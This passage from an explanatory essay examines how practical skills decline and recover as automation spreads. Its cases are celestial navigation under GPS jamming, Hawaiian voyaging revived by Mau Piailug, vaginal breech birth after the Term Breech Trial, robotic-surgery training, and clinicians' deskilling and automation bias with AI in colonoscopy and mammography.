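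If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 2,400 nautical miles from the point on Earth directly beneath it, on a large circle around that point. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where they cross. Sighting a third star confirms the position. Since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, a clock that is wrong by four seconds can put the position off by a nautical mile. A good navigator on a steady ship can get within a mile or two.

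The US Naval Academy dropped its required training in celestial navigation in the late 1990s because GPS was far more accurate and much easier to use. The Navy's officer programmes at universities soon did the same. The Navy began teaching the subject again to its ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy brought it back in the 2015–16 academic year, because officers worried that an enemy could jam the satellite signals or attack the computers.

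Restarting was fairly easy because the gap had lasted less than twenty years and many officers who had learned to use a sextant were still serving. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and international rules still require merchant ships' officers to learn it. The Naval Academy's new lessons, however, lasted only a few hours, which is enough to explain the method but not to learn to take a steady sight from a rolling deck. That takes practice, and an officer who never takes sights at sea will soon be no better at it than one who never had the lessons.

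Interference with GPS has since become common around war zones, mainly through jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns the satellite signals in radio noise, and the receiver usually reports the loss. Spoofing sends false signals, so the receiver shows a wrong position without warning, much as the one on the Royal Majesty did. In June 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport on land, an obvious error. An error of a few miles at sea would be far harder to notice. When the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah in May 2025, maritime analysts blamed interference with its satellite navigation.

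A sextant would have been of little use there, since an error of a mile or two is too large close to a reef. Near land, officers need radar distances, compass bearings on lighthouses and the depth of the water, all of which the Royal Majesty's officers had but did not use. Aircraft also need an alternative when GPS is jammed, as it has been near Russia. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month in 2024 because the landing procedure there depended on GPS, and resumed them once the airport had one that didn't.

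### Hōkūleʻa and a teacher from Satawal

Polynesians settled islands across the Pacific without instruments, but Hawaiians had stopped making long voyages centuries before Europeans arrived. By the twentieth century, no Hawaiian knew how to guide a canoe to a distant island. Some scholars doubted that Polynesians had ever known how, and the historian Andrew Sharp argued in 1956 that canoes had reached the most remote islands by drifting there accidentally.

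In 1973 the anthropologist Ben Finney, the artist Herb Kawainui Kāne and the sailor Tommy Holmes founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society to test this. They built a double-hulled canoe, Hōkūleʻa, and planned to sail it about 2,500 miles to Tahiti. They could draw on drawings and explorers' descriptions to design the canoe, but they had nobody in Hawaiʻi to navigate it. They found a navigator in Mau Piailug, from Satawal, a tiny island in Micronesia more than 3,000 miles west of Hawaiʻi, where fishermen still sailed between islands by the old methods. His grandfather had chosen him for the work when he was a small child.

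Satawal's navigators learn the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set, and use them as a compass. When one star climbs too high to steer by, they switch to another that rises at the same point. By day and under cloud, they hold a course by the angle at which ocean swells meet the hull, and feel any change in that angle through the canoe's motion. Terns that feed at sea and return to land at dusk show that an island is near before it comes into view.

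Piailug had never sailed to Tahiti, and the route took him under unfamiliar skies. The North Star sinks by one degree for every 60 nautical miles a canoe travels south, and disappears near the equator. He studied the southern sky in a planetarium, and the sailor and author David Lewis told him about the islands ahead. Hōkūleʻa left Maui on 1 May 1976 and reached Tahiti in early June. A boat following Hōkūleʻa recorded the canoe's position throughout, but nobody told Piailug. The voyage proved that a skilled navigator could find Tahiti on purpose, but not that any particular ancient voyage had happened that way.

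Hawaiians still could not navigate this way themselves. Piailug went home soon after the voyage, unhappy about quarrels among the crew. A second attempt to reach Tahiti, in 1978, ended within hours when the canoe capsized off Molokaʻi. The surfer Eddie Aikau paddled away to find help and disappeared. Nainoa Thompson, one of the crew, had been teaching himself the stars, partly in a planetarium in Honolulu. In 1979 he asked Piailug to come back and teach him.

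Piailug and Thompson spent months watching the sky and sea together, from the shore and on the water. Near the end, Piailug asked Thompson to point to Tahiti, far beyond the horizon, and then asked whether he could see it. Thompson answered that he could see it in his mind. Older hunters in Igloolik used the same kind of question to teach boys. In 1980 Thompson guided Hōkūleʻa to Tahiti and back. Piailug was on board but left the decisions to him.

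Like the first speakers of revived Wampanoag, Thompson could not learn from anyone in his own tradition. But unlike people restarting from documents, he had a teacher, Piailug, who could watch him make a judgment, correct it and sail with him to see how it turned out. Voyages also tested his skill clearly, by whether he found the island. Thompson made his own star compass with Hawaiian names and combined Piailug's teaching with methods he had worked out in the planetarium. No one can say how close the resulting method is to what Hawaiian navigators did eight hundred years ago, but Thompson's students have learned it well enough to guide canoes across the Pacific themselves.

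Piailug had broken with custom by teaching outsiders, partly because he feared that the young men of Satawal were losing interest in navigation. Missionaries, schools and motorboats had weakened it there long before GPS. In O'Connor's account, the Hōkūleʻa crew member Nāʻālehu Anthony held up a smartphone to an audience and said that it "can co-opt 3,000 years of knowledge by pressing a button". Hōkūleʻa's crews deal with this by having the navigator work without modern instruments, while an escort boat carries them for safety.

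In 2007 Piailug initiated five Hawaiians, including Thompson, and eleven others as master navigators. It was the first such ceremony on Satawal in about fifty years. Hawaiians had built him a voyaging canoe, the Alingano Maisu, and sailed it to Micronesia as a gift. Piailug died in 2010, and his son Sesario Sewralur has used the canoe to teach young people in Palau.

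## Breech birth and robotic surgery: clinical skills that trainees stopped practising

Doctors and midwives learn mostly on patients, so a change in treatment that helps patients can leave trainees with too little practice at something they will still occasionally have to do. Obstetrics went through such a change around 2000, when hospitals in many countries stopped offering vaginal birth to women whose babies were not lying head down.

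### Delivering a breech baby

Most babies turn head down in the last months of pregnancy, but 3 to 4 percent are still breech at the end, with the buttocks or feet lowest. The head is the largest part of the baby, and when it comes last it usually squeezes the umbilical cord, so the baby gets little oxygen until the head is out.

The attendant has to judge whether and when to step in. Pulling too early can make the baby's arms swing up beside the head, or tip the head back so that it gets stuck. An attendant who steps in has to find the arms, turn the baby to free them, and bend the head forward so that it fits through the pelvis.

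Written rules can set time limits for a breech birth, but a midwife cannot learn from those limits what a trapped arm feels like. Walker, Spillane and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility of team care for women*, describe OptiBreech, a British project that trains staff to deliver the whole baby within five minutes of the pelvis emerging and within seven minutes of first seeing both buttocks. About one in five of the births they studied needed no help.

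### The Term Breech Trial

*Breech birth at home* dates the decline of vaginal breech birth in Western countries to the 1980s, well before there was good evidence that caesareans were safer. Comparing past births could not show whether they were, because women who had caesareans differed in many ways from women who did not. Mary Hannah, a Canadian obstetrician, therefore organised a trial that randomly assigned 2,088 women at 121 centres in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth (Hannah and colleagues, 2000, *Planned caesarean section versus planned vaginal birth for breech presentation at term*).

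The researchers counted every woman in the group to which they had assigned her, however she gave birth. About 90 percent of the women assigned to a caesarean had one, and 57 percent of those assigned to vaginal birth gave birth vaginally. In the caesarean group, 17 of 1,039 babies (1.6 percent) died or had serious problems in the first weeks, compared with 52 of 1,039 (5.0 percent) in the vaginal group. Serious complications in mothers were about equally common, at 3.9 percent in the caesarean group and 3.2 percent in the vaginal group.

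For every 100 women, the caesarean policy meant about 47 more caesareans and 3.4 fewer babies who died or were seriously harmed, or one fewer for every 14 extra caesareans. Althaus, summarising the trial for the Guttmacher Institute, adds that it could take as few as 7 extra caesareans in countries where few babies die around birth, and as many as 39 elsewhere.

The Dutch caesarean rate for breech babies at term rose from 50 to 80 percent within two months, according to *Procedural Optimisation and Unmeasured Implementation in External Cephalic Version at Term*, and Dutch obstetric departments mostly attributed the speed of this change to patients' wishes. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) advised in *Mode of term single breech delivery* (2001) that planned vaginal breech birth "may no longer be appropriate". In Australia and New Zealand, the share of obstetricians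 who routinely offered planned vaginal breech birth for uncomplicated pregnancies fell from 72 to 20 percent (*The management of breech pregnancies in Australia and New Zealand*).

### Two years later

The researchers then followed some of the children to the age of two. *Outcomes of children at 2 years after planned cesarean birth* (Whyte and colleagues, 2004) reports results for 923 children from 85 of the centres. In the caesarean group, 14 had died or had delayed development (3.1 percent), compared with 13 in the vaginal group (2.8 percent). Most babies who had been seriously ill after birth had apparently recovered. With so few cases, though, the researchers could not rule out that planned caesarean had halved the risk or doubled it.

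Critics also questioned the original result. *Is Vaginal Breech Delivery Still a Safe Option?* summarises an analysis by the obstetrician Marek Glezerman, who found that some women in the vaginal group should not have been in the trial, because their babies weighed over four kilograms or had their heads tipped back. Standards of care differed greatly between centres. Glezerman also calculated that less skilled obstetricians attended more than 20 percent of the planned vaginal births, although the trial's rules called for an experienced clinician. *Revisiting the management of term breech presentation* reports that the trial group acknowledged some of these weaknesses.

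The trial's own data suggest that skill mattered a great deal. At breech births, the odds of serious harm to the baby were about 70 percent lower when the clinician present was experienced, in both their own judgement and that of their head of department. The researchers did not assign clinicians at random, so some of that difference may come from the hospitals where the experienced ones worked.

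A larger French and Belgian study, PREMODA, followed 8,105 women, of whom 2,526 planned a vaginal birth. Doctors applied strict criteria for who could attempt one, and the researchers found no significant difference in outcomes for the babies. Since the women and their doctors chose the plan, the vaginal group probably had easier pregnancies. In 2003, an expert group in Norway examined the country's records and found that breech babies born vaginally there had done better than either group in the trial (*Vaginal breech delivery*). Norwegian hospitals continued to offer vaginal birth to selected women.

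The move to planned caesareans still benefited babies. Vlemmix, Bergenhenegouwen and colleagues (2014), in *Term breech deliveries in the Netherlands*, studied 58,320 breech births between 1999 and 2007, a period when planned caesareans rose from 24 to 60 percent. Deaths around the time of birth fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per thousand, or about four fewer deaths a year among roughly 6,500 such births. The death rate among women who still planned a vaginal birth barely changed, from 1.7 to 1.6 per thousand, so the gain came from fewer women attempting it.

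Preventing one death took 338 caesareans, and each leaves a scar on the womb that can cause trouble in later pregnancies. More recent combined evidence still favours planned caesarean for the baby, but it also shows more severe complications for mothers. *Anesthetic approaches for malpresentation and multiple gestation* cites a hospital where planned vaginal birth carried a higher short-term risk for newborns despite a dedicated breech team and careful selection. Skill probably reduces the extra risk to the baby without eliminating it, and a well-informed woman could reasonably choose either kind of birth.

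### Too few births to learn from

In *Mode of term singleton breech delivery* (2006), ACOG reopened the option of vaginal breech birth but expected most physicians to prefer caesareans because their expertise was diminishing. Within five years, the loss of skill had become a reason for the policy that was causing it. British, French, Canadian and international bodies have since come to support the option as well, according to *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital*. ACOG repeated in *Mode of Term Singleton Breech Delivery* (2018) that planned vaginal birth could be reasonable for some women and that fewer practitioners could do it.

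Surveys of trainees show the shortage developing, but also that lack of skill was not the only obstacle. For *Obstetric trainees' experience in vaginal breech delivery*, Chinnock and Robson wrote to all 303 trainee obstetricians in Australia, and 65 percent replied. Final-year trainees had typically delivered 12 breech babies, and 53 percent felt confident, but only 11 percent intended to offer planned vaginal breech birth as specialists. Fear of being sued may explain part of that gap.

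In the Netherlands, the problem was more clearly a lack of practice. By 2018 only about 15 percent of Dutch breech babies at term were born vaginally. *Does vaginal breech delivery have a future despite low volumes for training?* (2018) reports that 65 percent of sixth-year trainees had not yet been cleared to handle such a birth alone. Some hospitals ran local training every quarter, but 29 percent of respondents never got any.

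British trainees have even fewer chances. More than 96 percent of babies who stay breech are born by caesarean, and vaginal breech births make up about 0.4 percent of all births. A hospital with 5,000 births a year would have about 20 vaginal breech births. OptiBreech expects a proficient attendant to have attended at least ten, including three in the past year. If each birth counted toward only one person's total, 20 births a year would keep six or seven people proficient, in a department that has to staff every night and weekend.

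Hospitals need such people even if every woman with a known breech baby chooses a caesarean, because staff sometimes discover the position only in labour, as happened with 11 of the 82 women in OptiBreech's first study. Ten years after the trial, an Australian obstetrician described a typical night call in O&G Magazine. A junior doctor phoned for permission to do a caesarean, then rang back about 20 minutes later from the operating theatre because the baby's buttocks were already visible. When asked how many breech babies he had delivered, he said he had seen one. The older doctor, who had trained in a unit keen on vaginal breech birth, told him to do nothing and came in to deliver the baby.

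Walker, Das and colleagues (2023), in *How safe is it to plan a vaginal breech birth*, report that poorly managed vaginal breech births account for 12 percent of British obstetric negligence claims involving cerebral palsy, though only about 0.3 percent of births are vaginal breech births. Breech birth would be riskier than average even with excellent staff, so the claims do not measure the effect of lost practice. But some of the women in these cases could not have avoided the risk by planning a caesarean, and they lose most when staff are out of practice.

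### Bringing the skill back

Frankfurt's university hospital offers the best evidence that new doctors can learn to manage vaginal breech births. An obstetrician there first watched at least ten, then managed ten under a senior teacher's supervision. Jennewein, Brüggmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience*, followed seven doctors through their first 20 births each after this training. Six of the 140 babies had serious problems that might have been related to the birth. The rate did not differ significantly between doctors who started with no experience and those who started with plenty, though with so few cases the study could have detected only a very large difference.

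At Frankfurt, women usually give birth upright or on all fours, so doctors often don't need to handle the baby. Two of the doctors had earlier learned a little about breech birth with the mother on her back. They used their hands to help in 28 of their 40 births and turned the mother on to her back in 19. The two complete beginners used their hands in 14 of 40 and turned the mother once. The earlier training evidently made it harder to adjust to the upright method.

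Frankfurt had enough births and a senior teacher, and most British hospitals have neither. OptiBreech set out in 2021 to build small teams in ordinary hospitals. Of the 29 hospitals that signed up, 13 never opened as study sites, and another three opened but recruited nobody. Some hospitals could not release staff for training during the COVID-19 pandemic, and at others senior staff objected. The original plan was to have a fully proficient attendant at 90 percent of the births, but several hospitals had so little experience that Walker and colleagues lowered the requirement to an attendant who had taken the course.

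Staff who had taken the course attended 35 of the 40 vaginal births, and fully proficient staff attended 27. At one of the leading hospitals, the first additional team member reached proficiency 21 months after the project began. The researchers estimated that training one midwife with little prior experience cost £10,213, about half of it for time spent at ten births.

One of the 82 babies in that first study had a serious adverse outcome, and none died. *OptiBreech Care IRAS 303028 feasibility data to 21 October 2024* (Walker, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a later group, in which 117 women planned a vaginal breech birth at some point and 54 gave birth vaginally. None of the 117 babies had severe problems, compared with 3 of 96 whose mothers had not planned a vaginal breech birth. The researchers say that detecting a real difference would take thousands of births, and that further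 research depends on new funding.

Simulation is cheaper and lets staff practise despite the shortage of breech births. *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models* (Yang and Bisits, 2025) describes a training programme for 20 staff at a Sydney hospital, which used videos and lifelike models of a baby and a mother's pelvis. Twelve finished, and on average they felt more confident and less anxious. One became less confident about handling a delay in the birth of the head, perhaps because the training had shown how difficult that can be. All agreed that a virtual-reality film was no better than an ordinary one. The study did not follow them to real births, but it cites earlier research in which staff used the right manoeuvres more often after simulation training.

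Hospitals can also bring in someone who already has the skill, as the Hawaiians did with Mau Piailug. Two Italian hospitals hired doctors experienced in vaginal twin and breech births and trained their own staff every quarter. *Evaluating the effect of two different training interventions* reports that the share of women expecting twins who gave birth vaginally rose from 9.2 to 40.8 percent, without worse results for mothers or babies. The study covered only 278 women, but it suggests that a department can recover a lost skill quickly when experienced people still work elsewhere.

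### Watching a robot operate

Robotic surgery became more common while trainees did less of it. US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012, according to a market research firm's figures quoted by UC Santa Barbara.

A surgeon doing an open operation works through a large cut and needs more than two hands. A resident (the American term for a doctor in specialist training) holds tissue aside, clears away blood and ties knots, and does more of the cutting over the years. The two work on the same few centimetres of the body at the same time, so the surgeon sees each movement of the resident's hands and can correct it immediately, much as Polanyi's master could.

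In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient, watches a magnified picture from inside the body, and uses hand controls to steer a camera and several instruments through small cuts. One person can control all of them, so the surgeon no longer needs the resident's hands for most of the operation. The resident helps set up the robot and change its instruments, but otherwise mostly watches a screen. To let the resident operate, the surgeon has to hand over the controls and stop working, and the patient spends longer under anaesthetic.

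Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, compared the two kinds of training in *Shadow Learning* (2018). He spent two years at five hospitals, watching 94 operations over 478 hours. He then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more leading teaching hospitals around the country. According to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), the surgeons had identified some of these trainees as high-performing and others as average, so Beane could ask what the better ones had done differently.

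In open surgery, residents learned by the approved route, taking on a little more of each operation as they improved. In robotic surgery, this route mostly failed. Beane says robotic trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". At that rate, a resident who would have worked for two hours in an open operation would get 6 to 12 minutes at the controls.

A small minority of trainees became competent anyway, by breaking the normal rules in three ways. They specialised in robotic surgery too early, sometimes as medical students, and neglected their general training. They spent hundreds of hours on simulators and recordings of operations when their hospitals expected them to learn in the operating theatre. They also found chances to work near the limit of their ability, operating on patients with little expert supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning", because it happened out of sight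 and hospitals tolerated it for its results.

Unsupervised practice is a poor way to train surgeons in general. Patients had not agreed to be operated on by an unsupervised beginner, the trainees who succeeded had gaps in other areas, and those who followed the rules fell behind. Beane relied on his own observations and the judgment of surgeons and trainees rather than a standard test of skill, and he chose leading hospitals, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. But lazier trainees or worse teachers would not easily explain the difference between open and robotic surgery, because he was comparing two ways of operating within the same profession.

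Breech birth and robotic surgery therefore need different remedies. The caesarean policy removed the opportunities to practise, and hospitals can only restore them by persuading more women to accept a vaginal birth or by sending the few who want one to the same place. Robotic operations still take place, but trainees have lost their share of the work, as may happen to junior office staff when software drafts the documents they used to draft. Any robotic operation could teach a trainee if the surgeon let them do part of it.

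The second kind of loss is also harder to see. Anyone can follow the decline in vaginal breech births in national birth records. But a list of the robotic operations a resident attended may suggest enough practice even if the resident used the controls for only a few minutes in each.

### Simulators, second consoles and case minimums

Training programmes have tried three main ways to give residents more practice. Many now require simulator exercises, which train the hands to use the controls without risk to a patient. In a randomised trial that Richard Satava and colleagues published in 2020, trainees who had completed a standard simulator course did better on a test with animal tissue than those who had only their usual training. This result supports the rehearsal that Beane's successful trainees did on their own, which required exercises make available to everyone. The test did not involve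 a whole operation on a patient, where the trainee also has to decide which tissue to cut and what to do when something bleeds.

A second console addresses the problem more directly. The surgeon and the resident each sit at a console and see the same picture, and the surgeon can give the resident control of one instrument and take it back at once. This restores some of the shared work of open surgery. But the operation does not require the surgeon to share control, so a resident can still spend four hours at the second console just watching.

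Case minimums, the numbers of operations a trainee must log before qualifying, put pressure on programmes to include trainees in operations. How much they help depends on what counts as a case. A rule that counts any attendance would have passed most of the residents Beane watched, but a rule based on minutes at the controls or completion of particular steps would not. Robots can record who is controlling the instruments, so hospitals could enforce the stricter rule without relying on memory.

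These reforms probably help, but the evidence that they improve performance on simulators is much stronger than the evidence that more residents now finish training able to operate alone. Testing whether more residents can would require repeating Beane's comparison in hospitals that have adopted the reforms. In 2022 Beane and colleagues were building an open training tool and database for robotic surgery, which could supply some of the missing measurements.

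## Colonoscopy and mammography with AI: loss of skill and missed machine errors

Surgical residents lost practice because the robot left them little to do, but doctors who use AI in a colonoscopy still do nearly all the work. An endoscopist steers a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The software analyses the same picture and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth on the lining. The doctor decides whether the box is right and removes the growth. Because the software helps only with spotting polyps, that is the skill doctors might lose.

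In a colonoscopy, doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths that can slowly turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### Four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used a trial already under way to measure doctors' unaided skill. Four Polish centres introduced detection software between late November and mid-December 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to randomly assigned dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's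 first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The plausible range for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5. If the drop is real, then in the winter these doctors missed the adenoma in about one in five patients in whom they would have found one in the autumn.

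The random dates make the winter's AI-on and AI-off days comparable, but they don't make autumn comparable with winter. The six-point difference comes from comparing those two seasons. The winter patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detection 31 percent lower in winter. They could adjust less well for why patients had come, since the reason was unknown for more than a third.

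The workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more hastily, but nobody recorded how long they took. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, considers the missing times an important gap in her review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. She also doubts that the result carries over to the United States, where doctors are expected to find adenomas in 35 percent of patients.

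On days with AI that winter, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of 734 patients. This rate was higher than on days without AI but lower than in the autumn, before anyone had the software, although the drop from autumn could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up for only part of this. A simpler possibility is that fewer of the winter patients had adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

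The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be chance. The rate fell most at the two centres that had done best in the autumn. People who do unusually well in one short period tend to be closer to average in the next, with or without new software, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. Doctors continued to find about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations.

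### The replies

The journal printed several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing under the same title, distinguished automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing folds of the bowel that the camera would otherwise miss. They consider this shift safe as long as hospitals ensure doctors can still manage when the software is absent or misleading.

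That may happen, but there is no evidence in the Polish figures that the doctors got better at anything else. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, were more worried. They pointed to an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors using the software moved their eyes less far across the screen and more often mistook normal lining for a polyp. They took this to mean that doctors were waiting for the box to appear instead of searching.

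Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their work was meant to generate a hypothesis and that the field now needed trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The same 13 endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. An examination counted as a success if the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

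| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The trial found no lasting harm or lasting learning. The experienced doctors hardly changed, while the less experienced ones found more polyps when the software was on. Some of that gain seemed to remain afterwards, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the highest initial detection rates did 338 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

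Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors used the software on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it entirely and had time to readjust. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under five millimetres, so if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped noticing tiny growths, it could not have detected the same loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results from that phase are close to meaningless.

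*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study closer to the Polish one, followed a single hospital for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it throughout. In 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving when working without the software, while weaker ones stayed at the same level.

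An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software and that the study included no beginners. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

The study's supplementary data contain a more troubling result, which Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without software and 16 in the rooms with it, although the two groups of patients were equally large. Henry and East suspect that the software's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura answered in the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too big for software to make much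 difference, and that the two groups probably differed in ways nobody had measured. Okumura's explanation seems more likely, but a randomised trial would settle the question better than either letter.

The Polish result is so far an isolated warning. Studies in two other countries did not reproduce it, but both differed too much from the Polish study to refute it.

### What the software adds while it is on

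There is much more evidence for the gain in detection. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7 percent of examinations with the software and 36.7 percent without. Detection of advanced growths rose less, from 11.5 to 12.7 percent.

Budzyń and colleagues questioned whether these trials overstate the software's benefit. If doctors who use the software on some days do worse on days without it, the unaided half of a trial underestimates ordinary practice. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a very large American study, offers a way around this problem because its comparison group worked at other hospitals. The health service for US military veterans gave the devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities, which were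 compared with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others, a net gain of 4.9 points.

So there is a benefit even when the comparison doctors have never had the software. It is smaller than the eight points in the pooled trials, which fits what Budzyń and colleagues suspected, but could also be because some of the veterans' doctors did not use the device every time. The study did not measure how well the doctors did with the device off, so it cannot show whether they lost skill.

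If the pooled gain of eight points and the Polish loss of six are taken at face value, a clinic that always has the software on gains roughly eight points. A clinic that has it in half its rooms gains eight in those rooms and loses six in the others, for a net gain of about one point.

Finding more adenomas does not necessarily prevent more cancers, because many of the extra ones are tiny. The *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), from the American Gastroenterological Association, estimates that for every 10,000 people examined, the software would prevent 11 cancers and 2 cancer deaths but lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The panel considered the evidence so uncertain that it recommended neither for nor against using the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*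 notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths.

### Radiologists and a machine that is wrong on purpose

When colonoscopy software draws a box around a harmless fold, the doctor loses a few seconds. A wrong answer about a whole scan is more dangerous, and researchers have planted such errors to test how doctors respond. The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and grade how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. Each mammogram carried a grade that supposedly came from an AI system.

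The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 80 percent of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81 percent and very experienced ones for 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20, 25 and 46 percent.

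Expertise therefore helped a good deal, but the most experienced participants were still wrong more often than right. The 46 percent is a loose estimate because it comes from only five people. The AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is much worse than anything a hospital would buy, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But a real system that rarely errs could strengthen the habit of agreeing with it, much as three years of reliable GPS did for the officers of the Royal Majesty.

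Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the rest. The trial had no group without the course, so it is unclear whether the course helped.

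### Screening a hundred thousand women

Laboratory experiments with planted errors exaggerate how often a machine is wrong. Screening trials show what happens when radiologists use a good system in normal practice, but not how they respond to its individual mistakes.

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram separately. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the great majority of examinations, and two read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the double-reading group. They did 44 percent less reading and raised hardly any more false alarms.

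The trial's most useful figure, published in 2026, is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that a woman or her doctor discovers between screenings, usually because of a lump. They are an independent check because a lump appears whether or not the software and the radiologist agreed that the mammogram was clear. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. If radiologists had missed many dangerous cancers because they trusted the software, the rate should have been clearly higher in the AI group.

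The radiologists in MASAI could already read mammograms before they used the software, so the trial measures how AI works for trained readers. Using AI also removed 44 percent of the readings. In a programme where a newer radiologist does one of the two readings and learns from disagreements with the other reader, those readings are part of the training. The trial was not designed to test what happens to radiologists who train without them.

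### Learning with the software on

Never-skilling should show up among trainees first, and the little evidence so far is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study separate from that of Budzyń and colleagues, compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. All had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 examinations that each did alone, with no software, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also found more of the flat growths that are easiest to overlook, and took about a minute longer over each inspection.

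This result is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The result is less firm than the total of 6,000 patients makes it look, because the study compared only three trainees with three others. Earlier research found that detection rates among trainees ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so one unusually careful person in the first group could account for much of the five-point gap. The study also did not assign trainees to groups at random.

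The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial kept their skill, but they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Their result may not apply to a beginner who has never searched a bowel without the software's boxes. Dominitz wondered in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) whether trainees would learn "to look for green boxes" instead of polyps. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) summarises the editorial published with his study, which warned that the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until somebody took the software away.

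Assisted results can hide a lack of unaided skill. If a training programme records only assisted results, its staff will see the weakest trainees improve, as the Norwegian ones did, and will have no reason to check how they perform without AI. Much the same applies to programmers who learn with AI. Any hospital could cheaply collect the measure that Orzeszko and colleagues used, which was unaided performance in the first months of independent work. It would be better still to measure this before trainees qualify.

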